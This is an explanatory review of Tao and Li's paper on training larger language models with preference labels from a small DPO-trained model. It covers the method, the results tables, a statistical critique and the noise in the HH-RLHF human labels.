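# "Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment" (Tao and Li, 2024)

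## The question the paper asks and the method it uses

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* is a machine-learning paper by Leitian Tao and Yixuan Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in September 2024, revised it in April 2025 and presented it that month as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The paper is about alignment in the narrow sense of training a large language model (LLM) to give answers that people judge helpful and harmless. Developers commonly do this with pairs of answers, each labeled to show which answer is better. Tao and Li ask how much it matters who or what supplies the labels. They trained a language model of 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on labels from people and had it label more pairs. They then trained models ten to a hundred times larger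 on those new labels. By their measures, the larger models did about as well as models trained on human labels, or slightly better.

### What labels cost

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach behind the original ChatGPT, people read such pairs and pick the better response. This is slow and expensive at scale. Lambert (2025), in the regularly updated textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more as of 2026, and sometimes more than ten dollars.

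In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model picks the better response. It is usually a large general-purpose model with written instructions on how to judge. Lambert estimates that such a label costs less than one cent. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues had earlier estimated that labeling a pair of short summaries cost 6 cents with AI and 67 cents with a human. The AI estimate covers judging each pair twice, with the responses in reverse order the second time, because the order could affect the model's choice.

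Tao and Li see drawbacks in both human labels, which take labour, and labels from a model of GPT-4's size, which take computing power and careful prompt design. They see a neglected option in between, the "weak LLM" of their title. This is a small model that takes little computing power to run and needs no elaborate prompt, because its developers have trained it for this one task.

The cost half of that argument is weaker now. In the main experiment, the small model labels roughly 50,000 pairs. At the 2023 rates, those labels would cost about $3,000 from a large model and $33,500 from people. At Lambert's 2026 rates, they would cost under $500 from a large model and at least $50,000 from people. Few people would use a 125-million-parameter labeller to save a few hundred dollars. How capable a labeller has to be is a more lasting question. A statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning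 from Human Feedback* (2026), describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with an AI model's estimate of it. Researchers then need to check how closely the estimate tracks human judgement and how its errors affect the model that learns from it. Tao and Li's experiments mostly address the second question.

They are also relevant to weak-to-strong generalization, which *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes as a strong model outperforming the weaker model whose labels it learned from. Researchers study it partly as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In this report, "teacher" means the small model that produces labels, and "student" means the larger model that learns from them. "Human labels" come from people, and "weak labels" come from the teacher.

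### From preferences to a loss function

Preference training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains a model that has learned to predict text in general to reproduce a set of good responses. SFT gives the model only examples to copy, while preference pairs also include examples of what to avoid.

To turn a pile of "this one is better" judgements into something a model can learn from, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

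$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. A reward model is a network that outputs these scores, and its developers fit it to maximize the probability of the preferences people expressed. In classic RLHF, the language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model to produce responses that score well. A penalty keeps the language model close to its SFT starting point, since the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

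This procedure involves several models and is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model, and Tao and Li use their method, DPO, for teacher and student alike. The derivation is short. For any reward function $r$, the policy (that is, the language model) that best trades reward against the penalty has a known form:

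$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute cheaply, depends on the prompt alone. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing except that difference. What remains contains only probabilities that language models can compute. With $g_\theta(y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the training loss is

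$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta; \pi_{\text{ref}}; D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_c) - g_\theta(y_r)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. The probability it assigns to a whole response $y$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens, or word pieces. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The function $\sigma$ is defined above, and the logarithms are natural.

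When $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability lead over the rejected one must be 10 units larger than under the reference model for the predicted preference to reach 73%. When $\beta$ is 0.5, 2 units are enough. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from its starting point.

At the first training step the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss equals $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the probability of the chosen response rises relative to that of the rejected one. Lambert points out that DPO often lowers both probabilities, but lowers that of the rejected response more. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates, and Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

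Training with DPO also yields an implicit reward, which matters more to Tao and Li than the loss itself. This is the quantity $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It behaves as a reward, so anyone who has trained a model with DPO can use it to score responses, including ones the model did not write. Tao and Li's title plays on the subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

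### The three steps

Tao and Li start with two sets of preference pairs, each pair consisting of a prompt and two responses. People have marked the better response in the labelled set but not in the unlabelled set.

The first step trains the teacher, which in the main runs is OPT-125M, the smallest of a family of open models that Meta released in 2022. SFT on the responses that people preferred in the labelled set produces a model $\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}$ (the $w$ stands for "weak"). DPO on the preference pairs from the same set, with $\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}$ as the reference, then produces the finished teacher $\pi_w$. The SFT stage also prepares the reference model for DPO, which works best when that model resembles the source of the responses. Here other models wrote the responses, and Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the preferred ones in such cases to reduce the mismatch.

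In the second step the teacher labels the unlabelled set. It generates no text. For each of the two responses Tao and Li compute the implicit reward

$$r_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

and label the response with the higher value as preferred.

In an invented example, a user asks how to keep basil alive indoors, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The finished teacher assigns response A a log-probability of −42, up from −45 under the SFT version. It assigns response B a log-probability of −30, up from −31.

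| Invented example | Log-probability before DPO | Log-probability after DPO | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | −45 | −42 | +3 | 0.3 |
| Response B | −31 | −30 | +1 | 0.1 |

The teacher ranks A above B, even though it assigns B a probability about 160,000 times higher ($e^{12}$). Raw probability would be a poor guide to quality because each additional token lowers it, which favors short and commonplace answers. Dividing by the SFT model's probability removes much of that effect and leaves the change that preference training made. In this example, training on human labels raised A's probability by a larger factor than B's.

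The procedure discards the size of the lead. In the example, a lead of 0.2 corresponds under Bradley-Terry to a 55% chance that A is the better response, but the label records only that A won. The next step therefore treats pairs with a small lead the same as pairs with a large one.

The third step trains the student on these weak labels. The students were OPT models with 1.3, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters and, in some runs, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. Like the teacher, the student is trained first with SFT and then with DPO. SFT uses the responses that the teacher chose, and DPO uses the teacher's labels, with the student's own SFT version as the reference.

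The scheme does not require the teacher to be a DPO model. Tao and Li chose DPO to keep one training method throughout. In an appendix, they replaced the teacher with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and got similar results.

### The data and the comparison with human labels

Most of the experiments use HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), a public collection of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. Each item has a conversation and two possible next replies, and crowd workers picked the reply they found more helpful and harmless. After removing items longer than 512 tokens, Tao and Li had about 100,000 training pairs and 11,000 test items. The second dataset, Reddit TL;DR, pairs Reddit posts with short summaries that human evaluators judged for quality. It supplied 92,000 training pairs and 8,000 test items. For the main runs, Tao and Li used half of each training set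 as labelled data and the other half as unlabelled data. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 for the dialogues and 0.5 for the summaries.

People had already labelled every pair in the unlabelled set, but Tao and Li hid those labels from the teacher. This let them compare training on the teacher's labels with training on human ones. For every student, they trained a second model from the same base model on the same pairs, using the original human labels. Both models then answered the test prompts, and a separate, larger reward model scored the answers. Tao and Li call this score the gold reward and used it in place of human judges. Since the two models share their size, prompts and candidate responses, a consistent gap between their scores should come from the labels.

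The method extends human feedback to more pairs rather than replacing it, because the teacher learns what people prefer only from the human labels in the labelled set. Tao and Li relate the method to semi-supervised learning, an older family of techniques in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

In the main dialogue runs, the weak-label student and its twin each depend on about 50,000 human labels, which in the weak-label student's case were all used to train the teacher. Because the split is random, the twin also shows roughly what a developer would get by skipping the teacher and training the student directly on the labelled set. A tie in these runs therefore means that passing human labels through a very small model loses little, but the method still saves no labels. Saving labels requires a smaller labelled set, which Tao and Li tried in further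 runs, going down to one sixteenth of the data. At that size, the teacher is trained on about 6,000 human labels and then labels the remaining 94,000 pairs.

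## How students trained on weak labels compare with students trained on human labels

### The main scores

In all eleven main comparisons, the student trained on weak labels scored higher than its counterpart trained on human labels. Tao and Li scored each student by the average gold reward of its answers to all the test prompts. The teacher was OPT-125M in every comparison.

| Data | Student | Weak labels | Human labels | Lead of weak labels |
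|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogues | OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 | 0.21 |
| | OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 | 0.20 |
| | OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 | 0.46 |
| | OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 | 0.22 |
| | Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 | 0.71 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 | 0.32 |
| | Gemma-7B | 7.49 | 7.28 | 0.21 |
| TL;DR summaries | OPT-1.3B | 3.29 | 2.71 | 0.58 |
| | OPT-2.7B | 3.76 | 3.45 | 0.31 |
| | OPT-6.7B | 4.03 | 3.83 | 0.20 |
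| | OPT-13B | 4.42 | 4.17 | 0.25 |

Different reward models scored the dialogues and the summaries, so the two sets of scores are on different scales. Neither scale has a natural unit, but the dialogue scores give some idea of how large a lead of 0.2 is. Before fine-tuning, OPT-1.3B scores about 2.2. Training on weak labels raises its score by 2.6, and training on human labels raises it by 2.4. Using OPT-2.7B instead adds roughly another 0.75 with either kind of label, so the choice of base model affects the score much more than the source of the labels does.

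If gold rewards behave like the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, the formula can convert each lead into a chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 0.2 would give a 55% chance, and Mistral-7B's lead of 0.71, the largest in the table, would give 67%. Actual win rates would probably be closer to 50%, because the scores of individual answers vary widely around the averages.

### Other training settings

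Students trained on weak labels mostly still outscore those trained on human labels when the method changes, but the margin varies. Tao and Li tried two other small open models as teachers, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M. The OPT-1.3B student scored 4.87 with Pythia's labels, slightly higher than with OPT-125M's. With GPT-Neo's labels it scored 4.55, below the 4.63 it reached with human labels. The Mistral-7B student scored 8.01 with Pythia's labels and 7.27 with GPT-Neo's, against 7.19 with human labels. Switching between small teachers of about the same size can therefore change the OPT-1.3B student's score by 0.32, more than the 0.21 difference between weak and human labels in the main run.

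They also varied β, the setting that controls how far DPO lets a model move from its starting point, again with OPT-1.3B as the student:

| β | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 4.81 | 4.84 | 4.56 | 4.55 | 4.44 |
| Human labels | 4.50 | 4.63 | 4.17 | 4.08 | 4.04 |

Both students do best at 0.1, the value used in the main dialogue experiments. The gap between them is also narrowest there, so Tao and Li did not pick a setting that favored weak labels.

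Skipping SFT has a larger effect. When DPO starts from the raw OPT-1.3B model, the scores fall to 3.83 with weak labels and 3.77 with human labels, so the weak-label student's lead shrinks from 0.21 to 0.06. Much of the lead may come from SFT, since the labels also determine which responses the model learns to imitate during that stage, but one run of each kind is limited evidence for this.

The student scored 4.86 with an ordinary reward model as its teacher and 4.84 with the DPO scorer. This fits the direct comparison of the two kinds of scorer in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024). On test data similar to the training data, each was the more accurate about half the time. On unfamiliar data, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, and the DPO scorer's accuracy was 3 percentage points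 lower on average. Tao and Li's teacher only labels pairs from the dataset it learned from, so their experiment doesn't test it on unfamiliar data. A developer whose unlabelled pairs came from somewhere else would have reason to prefer the ordinary reward model.

Tao and Li also tested whether the student merely copies its teacher. For each test prompt, they measured how similar in meaning each model's answer was to the response that people had preferred, then compared these similarity scores between models. The weak-label student's scores matched those of the student trained on human labels (R² = 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match) better than they matched the teacher's (R² = 0.49). This is weak evidence that the student is independent of its teacher, because the two students share a base model at least ten times the teacher's size. Their answers would probably be more like each other's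 than like the teacher's under almost any labels.

### Larger teachers

Tao and Li also tested whether three teachers larger than the 125-million-parameter model would produce even better labels for the OPT-1.3B student.

| Source of labels | Preparation for the task | Student's gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | trained on the labelled set | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | trained on the labelled set | 4.78 |
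| Llama-3-8B | trained on the labelled set | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | written instructions only | 4.52 |
| Crowd workers | | 4.63 |

Tao and Li conclude that the size of a trained teacher has little effect on how useful its labels are. Llama-3-8B is 64 times as large as OPT-125M, but the student trained on Llama-3-8B's labels scored only 0.07 higher.

Tao and Li also conclude that a small model trained for the task can be a better teacher than a much larger one that relies on a prompt. That may be true, but the GPT-4 result is hard to interpret because GPT-4 differs from OPT-125M in both size and task training, and the experiment does not separate their effects. GPT-4 received a prompt that Lee and colleagues had suggested for RLAIF and no training on HH-RLHF labels, while the other teachers had each learned from about 50,000 choices by the same crowd workers. Size made little difference among the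 trained teachers, so the lack of training is the more likely reason for GPT-4's low score. Training a model of GPT-4's class on the labelled set would have tested this directly. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to how well current models label from a prompt.

The student in this test, OPT-1.3B, is also small. It may be unable to make use of better labels, in which case it would perform about the same with any competent teacher. Tao and Li did not repeat the test with OPT-13B or Mistral-7B, which would be better able to benefit from a stronger teacher.

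### Is the lead larger than chance?

The main dialogue scores all come from one random split of the data into labelled and unlabelled sets. With 11,000 test prompts, the choice of prompts adds very little uncertainty. If the gold rewards of individual answers had a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of the average would be about 0.03. But that figure describes only one pair of trained models. Another split would produce a different teacher with different errors, and two different students.

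Tao and Li therefore repeated the OPT-1.3B comparison on five further random splits. The weak-label students averaged 4.81 and the human-label students 4.67, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The lead is 0.14, a third smaller than in the main run. Taking "variances" literally, and treating the two groups of runs as unpaired, the standard error of that lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12}{5} + \frac{0.14}{5}} \approx 0.23$$

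The lead is then about 0.6 standard errors. If the source of the labels made no difference, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would still turn up more than half the time. Researchers sometimes write "variance" when they mean standard deviation, and on that reading the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12^2 + 0.14^2}{5}} \approx 0.08$$

That puts the lead at about 1.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 13% of the time. With so few runs, the lead would have to be 2.3 standard errors to meet the conventional 5% threshold, and it falls short under either reading.

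This calculation probably overstates the uncertainty in the difference between the students a little. Within each split, both students learn from the same pairs of responses, so their scores may rise and fall together. A paired test on the five differences would remove that shared variation and could give a clearer answer, but Tao and Li did not publish the scores for each split.

The consistency of the weak labels' lead is more impressive than its size. Weak labels lead in 27 of the 31 published gold-reward comparisons between human labels and a small DPO-trained teacher, a count that includes the comparisons discussed below but leaves out the average over five splits. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result this lopsided would almost never occur. However, the comparisons are far from independent. Eight of them are new scores for the same four pairs of students. Most of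 the dialogue comparisons rely on a single split and a single OPT-125M teacher, so a lucky draw there would favor weak labels in nearly all of them. The summarization comparisons, in which weak labels lead for all four students, deserve extra weight because they use different data and a newly trained teacher.

Tao and Li describe their conclusions as "statistically stable" across splits. That is fair for the claim that weak labels match human labels, but the claim that they outperform human labels is less well supported. A small real advantage looks more likely than not, though these runs do not establish it.

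### How many human labels the method saves

The main runs save no human labels, so only the runs with a smaller labelled set can show a saving. These runs again used OPT-125M as the teacher, and the student was OPT-1.3B. In each run, the comparison student learned from the original human labels for all the remaining pairs.

| Labelled share | Human labels used for the weak-label student | Human labels used for its twin | Score, weak labels | Score, human labels |
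|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | about 6,000 | about 94,000 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| 1/8 | 12,500 | 87,500 | 4.72 | 4.74 |
| 1/4 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 4.78 | 4.69 |
| 1/2 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 4.84 | 4.63 |

For a developer with a labelling budget, the result in the 1/8 row is the most interesting in the paper. The student trained on weak labels came within 0.02 of the matching student trained on human labels, but required only one seventh as many human labels. At a dollar per label, that would save $75,000.

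Students trained on human labels, however, scored lowest (4.37) when they had the most labels, and the score rose by 0.37 when the number of labels fell from 94,000 to 87,500. More labels of the same kind should not make a student that much worse, so something else must be affecting the scores. It could be chance in the training run or in the choice of pairs. The length of training also varies, because each student goes through its data once and so takes nearly twice as many training steps on 94,000 pairs as on 50,000. Whatever the cause, it produces differences larger than most of the leads in the main table. It may also explain the weak-label student's low score in the same row as the 4.37, which would otherwise suggest a badly trained teacher.

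The test also lacks an important baseline. A developer with 12,500 human labels could skip the teacher and train the student on them directly. The twin can stand in for that student in the half-and-half split, but in the other rows it has many more human labels than the developer would. Tao and Li report no student trained directly on 12,500 or 6,000 human labels, so it is unclear how much the teacher contributes. In the human-label column, cutting the labels from 87,500 to 50,000 lowered the score by only 0.11. If scores stay that flat at smaller sizes, direct training on 12,500 labels might do about as well as the whole procedure. A later re-test, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), is relevant to this question.

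### The reward models that scored the answers

All of these comparisons rely on gold reward, so Tao and Li repeated the OPT dialogue comparison with two other reward models, each with its own scale: RM-Mistral-7B and a smaller one based on the language model DeBERTa.

| Student | RM-Mistral-7B: weak | RM-Mistral-7B: human | DeBERTa: weak | DeBERTa: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 9.63 | 8.67 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
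| OPT-2.7B | 10.38 | 9.68 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| OPT-6.7B | 11.01 | 10.42 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| OPT-13B | 11.24 | 10.65 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Students trained on weak labels do better than students trained on human labels in seven of the eight comparisons, but the size of the gain depends on which reward model scores them. With RM-Mistral-7B, OPT-1.3B trained on weak labels scores nearly as high as OPT-2.7B trained on human labels, so switching to weak labels helps OPT-1.3B almost as much as doubling its size. With DeBERTa, OPT-1.3B gains nothing from weak labels. The gain measured by the main gold reward model falls between these two.

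Tao and Li chose all three from the leaderboard of *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models. *RewardBench* reports weaknesses in reasoning and instruction-following among the models it tested, and differences in how readily they favor refusals. Those differences matter for HH-RLHF because some of its prompts test whether a model avoids harmful answers.

The main gold reward model is a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on Unified-Feedback, a very large collection of preference pairs. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used the same model as its gold standard, but there the model had also labelled the training data, so its scores were correct by definition. In Tao and Li's experiments the target is what people actually prefer, which a reward model can only estimate roughly. In Yang and colleagues' tests,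 a standard 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs agreed with held-out labels 72% of the time.

The reward models' training data also partly overlaps with the data under test. The card for RM-Mistral-7B on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF among the model's training data. If Unified-Feedback also contains HH-RLHF, the main gold reward model learned from the same crowd workers' choices. Its scores would then not be an independent check on those workers' judgement, although it would still be scoring new answers written by the students, not answers it had memorized.

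The overlap could bias the comparison in either direction. A reward model that has learned the crowd workers' preferences might score the human-label student higher, since that student learned from the same people. But the teacher was also fitted to these people's choices, and it may have picked up the same superficial patterns as the reward model. A student trained on the teacher's labels would then score higher for following those patterns, even if human readers saw no improvement. One such pattern may be a preference for length, since *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) describes a tendency for models that judge answers to give longer ones higher scores. Tao and Li do not report how long their students' answers were. RM-Mistral-7B, which definitely learned from HH-RLHF labels, shows a large lead for weak labels. This may reflect a bias toward the weak-label student, but a more accurate reward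 model could produce the same result if the lead were real.

### GPT-4 as a judge

Tao and Li also had GPT-4 compare the students' answers, which helps because GPT-4 is not a reward model of this kind. They used 100 random test prompts and five pairs of students, built from the three smaller OPT models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For each prompt, they gave GPT-4 both answers, and it rated each from 1 to 10 on qualities including helpfulness, harmlessness and level of detail. The weak-label students won close to 50% of the time in all five pairs, even with Mistral-7B, where the lead in gold reward is largest.

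This supports a tie, but the test is too small to detect a modest lead. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about 10 percentage points. Reliably telling a true win rate of 55% from 50% would take around 800 comparisons. Errors by the judge also pull the result toward 50%. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 judge, agreed with people on 81% of answer pairs from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a student whose answers are better in 60% of comparisons will appear to win 56%. The order of the answers can also affect the judge's choice. Tao and Li prompted GPT-4 to ignore the order, but they do not describe repeating each comparison with the answers swapped, as Lee and colleagues did when they used a model to label summaries.

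Human preferences enter the experiments through the training labels, but models rate all of the students' answers.

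## What the weak labels contain and why they might work

In the main dialogue run, the teacher's labels match the human labels on only 60.6% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was much lower in a later re-test. At 60.6% agreement, about 20,000 of the roughly 50,000 pairs trained the student to prefer the response a crowd worker had rejected, yet the student scored at least as well as the same model trained on human labels. Tao and Li examined the pairs to find out why.

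### Which wrong labels do harm

Tao and Li split the pairs by whether the teacher's label matched the human one and trained a separate OPT-1.3B student on each group. As a control, they reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels, so that 60.6% remained correct, the same rate at which the teacher's labels matched the human ones. They then trained students on this full set and separately on its reversed and unreversed parts.

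The table also gives the average gold-reward gap in each set, which is the score of the response labelled better minus that of the other. Tao and Li report the first three gaps. The last three follow from the gap of 1.52 that they report for human labels, because a random sample of pairs should have about the same average.

| Training pairs | Match with human labels | Gold-reward gap | Student's gold reward |
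|---|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 60.6% | 1.23 | 4.84 |
| Weak labels that agree with human labels | 100% | 2.27 | 4.78 |
| Weak labels that disagree | 0% | −0.36 | 4.01 |
| Human labels, 39.4% reversed at random | 60.6% | about 0.32 | 3.91 |
| The unreversed labels only | 100% | about 1.52 | 4.57 |
| The reversed labels only | 0% | about −1.52 | 1.53 |

Training the untuned OPT-1.3B only on labels that contradict the crowd workers raised its score by 1.79 when the labels came from the teacher, and lowered it by 0.69 when they came from random reversal. When the contradictory labels were mixed with labels that agree with the crowd workers, the teacher's did no harm (4.78 without them, 4.84 with them), while the random ones lowered the score by 0.66.

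The gaps account for much of this. Where teacher and crowd workers agree, the chosen response scores 2.27 higher than the rejected one. Where they disagree, the teacher's choice scores only 0.36 lower than the crowd worker's. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the gap for the weak labels as a whole:

$$0.606 \times 2.27 - 0.394 \times 0.36 \approx 1.23$$

Human labels pick the other response in the second group, so the minus sign becomes a plus and the sum comes to 1.52. The weak labels thus keep about 80% of the human gap while contradicting 39% of the human labels. Random reversals fall on clear and close pairs alike, and keep only about a fifth of it:

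$$(0.606 - 0.394) \times 1.52 \approx 0.32$$

Tao and Li conclude that the teacher errs mainly when the two responses are similar in quality. The average gap of −0.36 shows that when the teacher and the crowd workers disagree, the responses they prefer differ little in quality on average. This does not prove the conclusion, because large gaps in opposite directions could cancel out.

### Where the teacher and the crowd workers disagree

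Tao and Li write that the teacher's choice was better in "nearly half" of its disagreements with the crowd worker. The figure is 44.3%, measured by gold reward, so the crowd worker's choice was better in most of them. GPT-4, comparing the two responses directly, preferred the teacher's choice 46% of the time. The teacher does correct some human labels, as Tao and Li say, but it makes slightly more of them worse. By gold reward, its choice is better than the crowd worker's in about 17% of all pairs and worse in about 22%.

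In one of the paper's examples, a user asks which vegetables have the most health benefits. The crowd worker preferred a reply that only asked whether the user meant nutrients. The teacher preferred one that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage as good sources of vitamins and fiber. The gold reward model scored the teacher's choice 6.82 and the crowd worker's 3.25. Most readers would probably agree with the teacher, but the wide gap in scores means this was not a close case.

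Better evidence that the disputed pairs are close comes from repeated judgements. Tao and Li drew samples of 100 pairs from both groups and asked GPT-4 ten times which response in each pair was better. They measured consistency as the share of the ten answers that fell on the more popular side, which can range from 0.5 to 1. It averaged 0.84 where teacher and crowd workers agree and 0.66 where they disagree. Even 0.66 overstates how firm GPT-4's preferences were, since ten coin flips seldom split exactly five and five. On this measure, coin flips would average

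$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{10} \cdot \frac{5}{2^{10}}\binom{10}{5} \approx 0.62$$

GPT-4 would reach 0.66 if it gave the same answer every time on one disputed pair in ten and answered at random on the other nine. It therefore had little or no stable preference on most of these pairs. The later re-test uses this pattern by giving more weight to pairs on which the teacher is confident.

### How reliable the human labels are

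Many of the human labels in HH-RLHF are hard to defend, so a match of only 60.6% does not necessarily mean the weak labels are bad. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which Tao and Li co-authored, reports that for more than a quarter of the labels, few or none of eight highly ranked reward models agreed with the human choice. People who re-read a sample found plain mistakes, such as a preference for a reply that ignored the user's question. They also found pairs in which both responses were harmful or wrong, and pairs in which reasonable people want different things, such as the choice between a direct answer and a follow-up question in the vegetable example.

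The dataset's makers had noticed the problem earlier. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers on only about 63% of pairs. Agreement was similar in *Safe RLHF* (2023), where crowd workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared one person's choice with the majority of three others, allowed "equal" as an answer, and found 62.7% agreement. Careful selection of labellers helps. Those in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), who had passed a screening test, agreed about 73% of the time.

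A rough calculation shows what this means for the teacher. Suppose one response in each pair really is better, and researchers and crowd workers each pick it with the same probability $h$, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$h^2 + (1-h)^2 = 0.63 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx 0.755$$

If the teacher is right with probability $q$, it matches the crowd workers' labels at the rate

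$$qh + (1-q)(1-h) = 0.606 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.71$$

Under these assumptions, the teacher is right about 71% of the time and a crowd worker about 75%, so the gap is much smaller than it looks from the 60.6% figure. The gap estimated from the gold rewards is similar, at 4 or 5 percentage points. The assumptions are crude, because some pairs are harder than others and people share biases. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the roughly 320 pairs behind their 63% were a poor sample.

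By the same arithmetic, a perfect labeller would match only about 75% of the human labels. Yeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF with DPO, and it matched 72% of the labels in the test set. Human error therefore explains only part of OPT-125M's low score, and the model also misses a good deal that a larger one can learn from the same data.

Many pairs may have no right answer for a labeler to get wrong. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) studied two other datasets in which several people had judged each pair. It estimated each annotator's reliability and used that to infer the most likely true preference. Simple pooling of the votes had produced ties on about 12% of pairs, and the adjustment raised that share to 29% in one dataset and 32% in the other. HH-RLHF probably has fewer ties, because its makers left out the comparisons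 in which workers expressed the weakest preference. It also has no label for a tie, so any that remain are labeled with an arbitrary winner.

### Learning from a difference

In Tao and Li's test, the student taught by Llama-3-8B gained only 0.07 over the one taught by OPT-125M, a smaller difference than we would expect if Llama-3-8B labels more accurately. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) suggest a reason: preference training can improve a model even when both responses in a pair are no better than what it already writes, as long as the chosen one is better than the rejected one, because the model learns from the difference, or delta, between them.

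Geng and colleagues tested this on Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had used GPT-4o to label responses from much larger models. They started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same prompts, but took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter model and every rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without a labeller. The resulting model averaged 63.4 on eleven benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the original recipe and 57.2 for the SFT checkpoint. Always preferring the larger model's response is a crude rule, but it agreed with GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of pairs. Labelling the pairs with GPT-4o instead did not improve the average (62.9).

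Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets with gaps of different sizes. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale, then leveled off. Tao and Li's results follow a similar pattern, although they use a different scale. Students trained on data with gaps of 1.23, 1.52 and 2.27 all score between 4.57 and 4.84, while the student trained on data with a gap of 0.32 scores 3.91. If the plateau on their scale starts below 1.23, weak labels and human labels are both on it, and we would expect the two students to tie and a better teacher to help only a little.

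The direction of the difference still matters. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter relative, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 63.2. Yet the student that Tao and Li trained only on disagreements gained 1.79, even though the average gap there is −0.36, which should have made it slightly worse if Geng and colleagues' result carried over.

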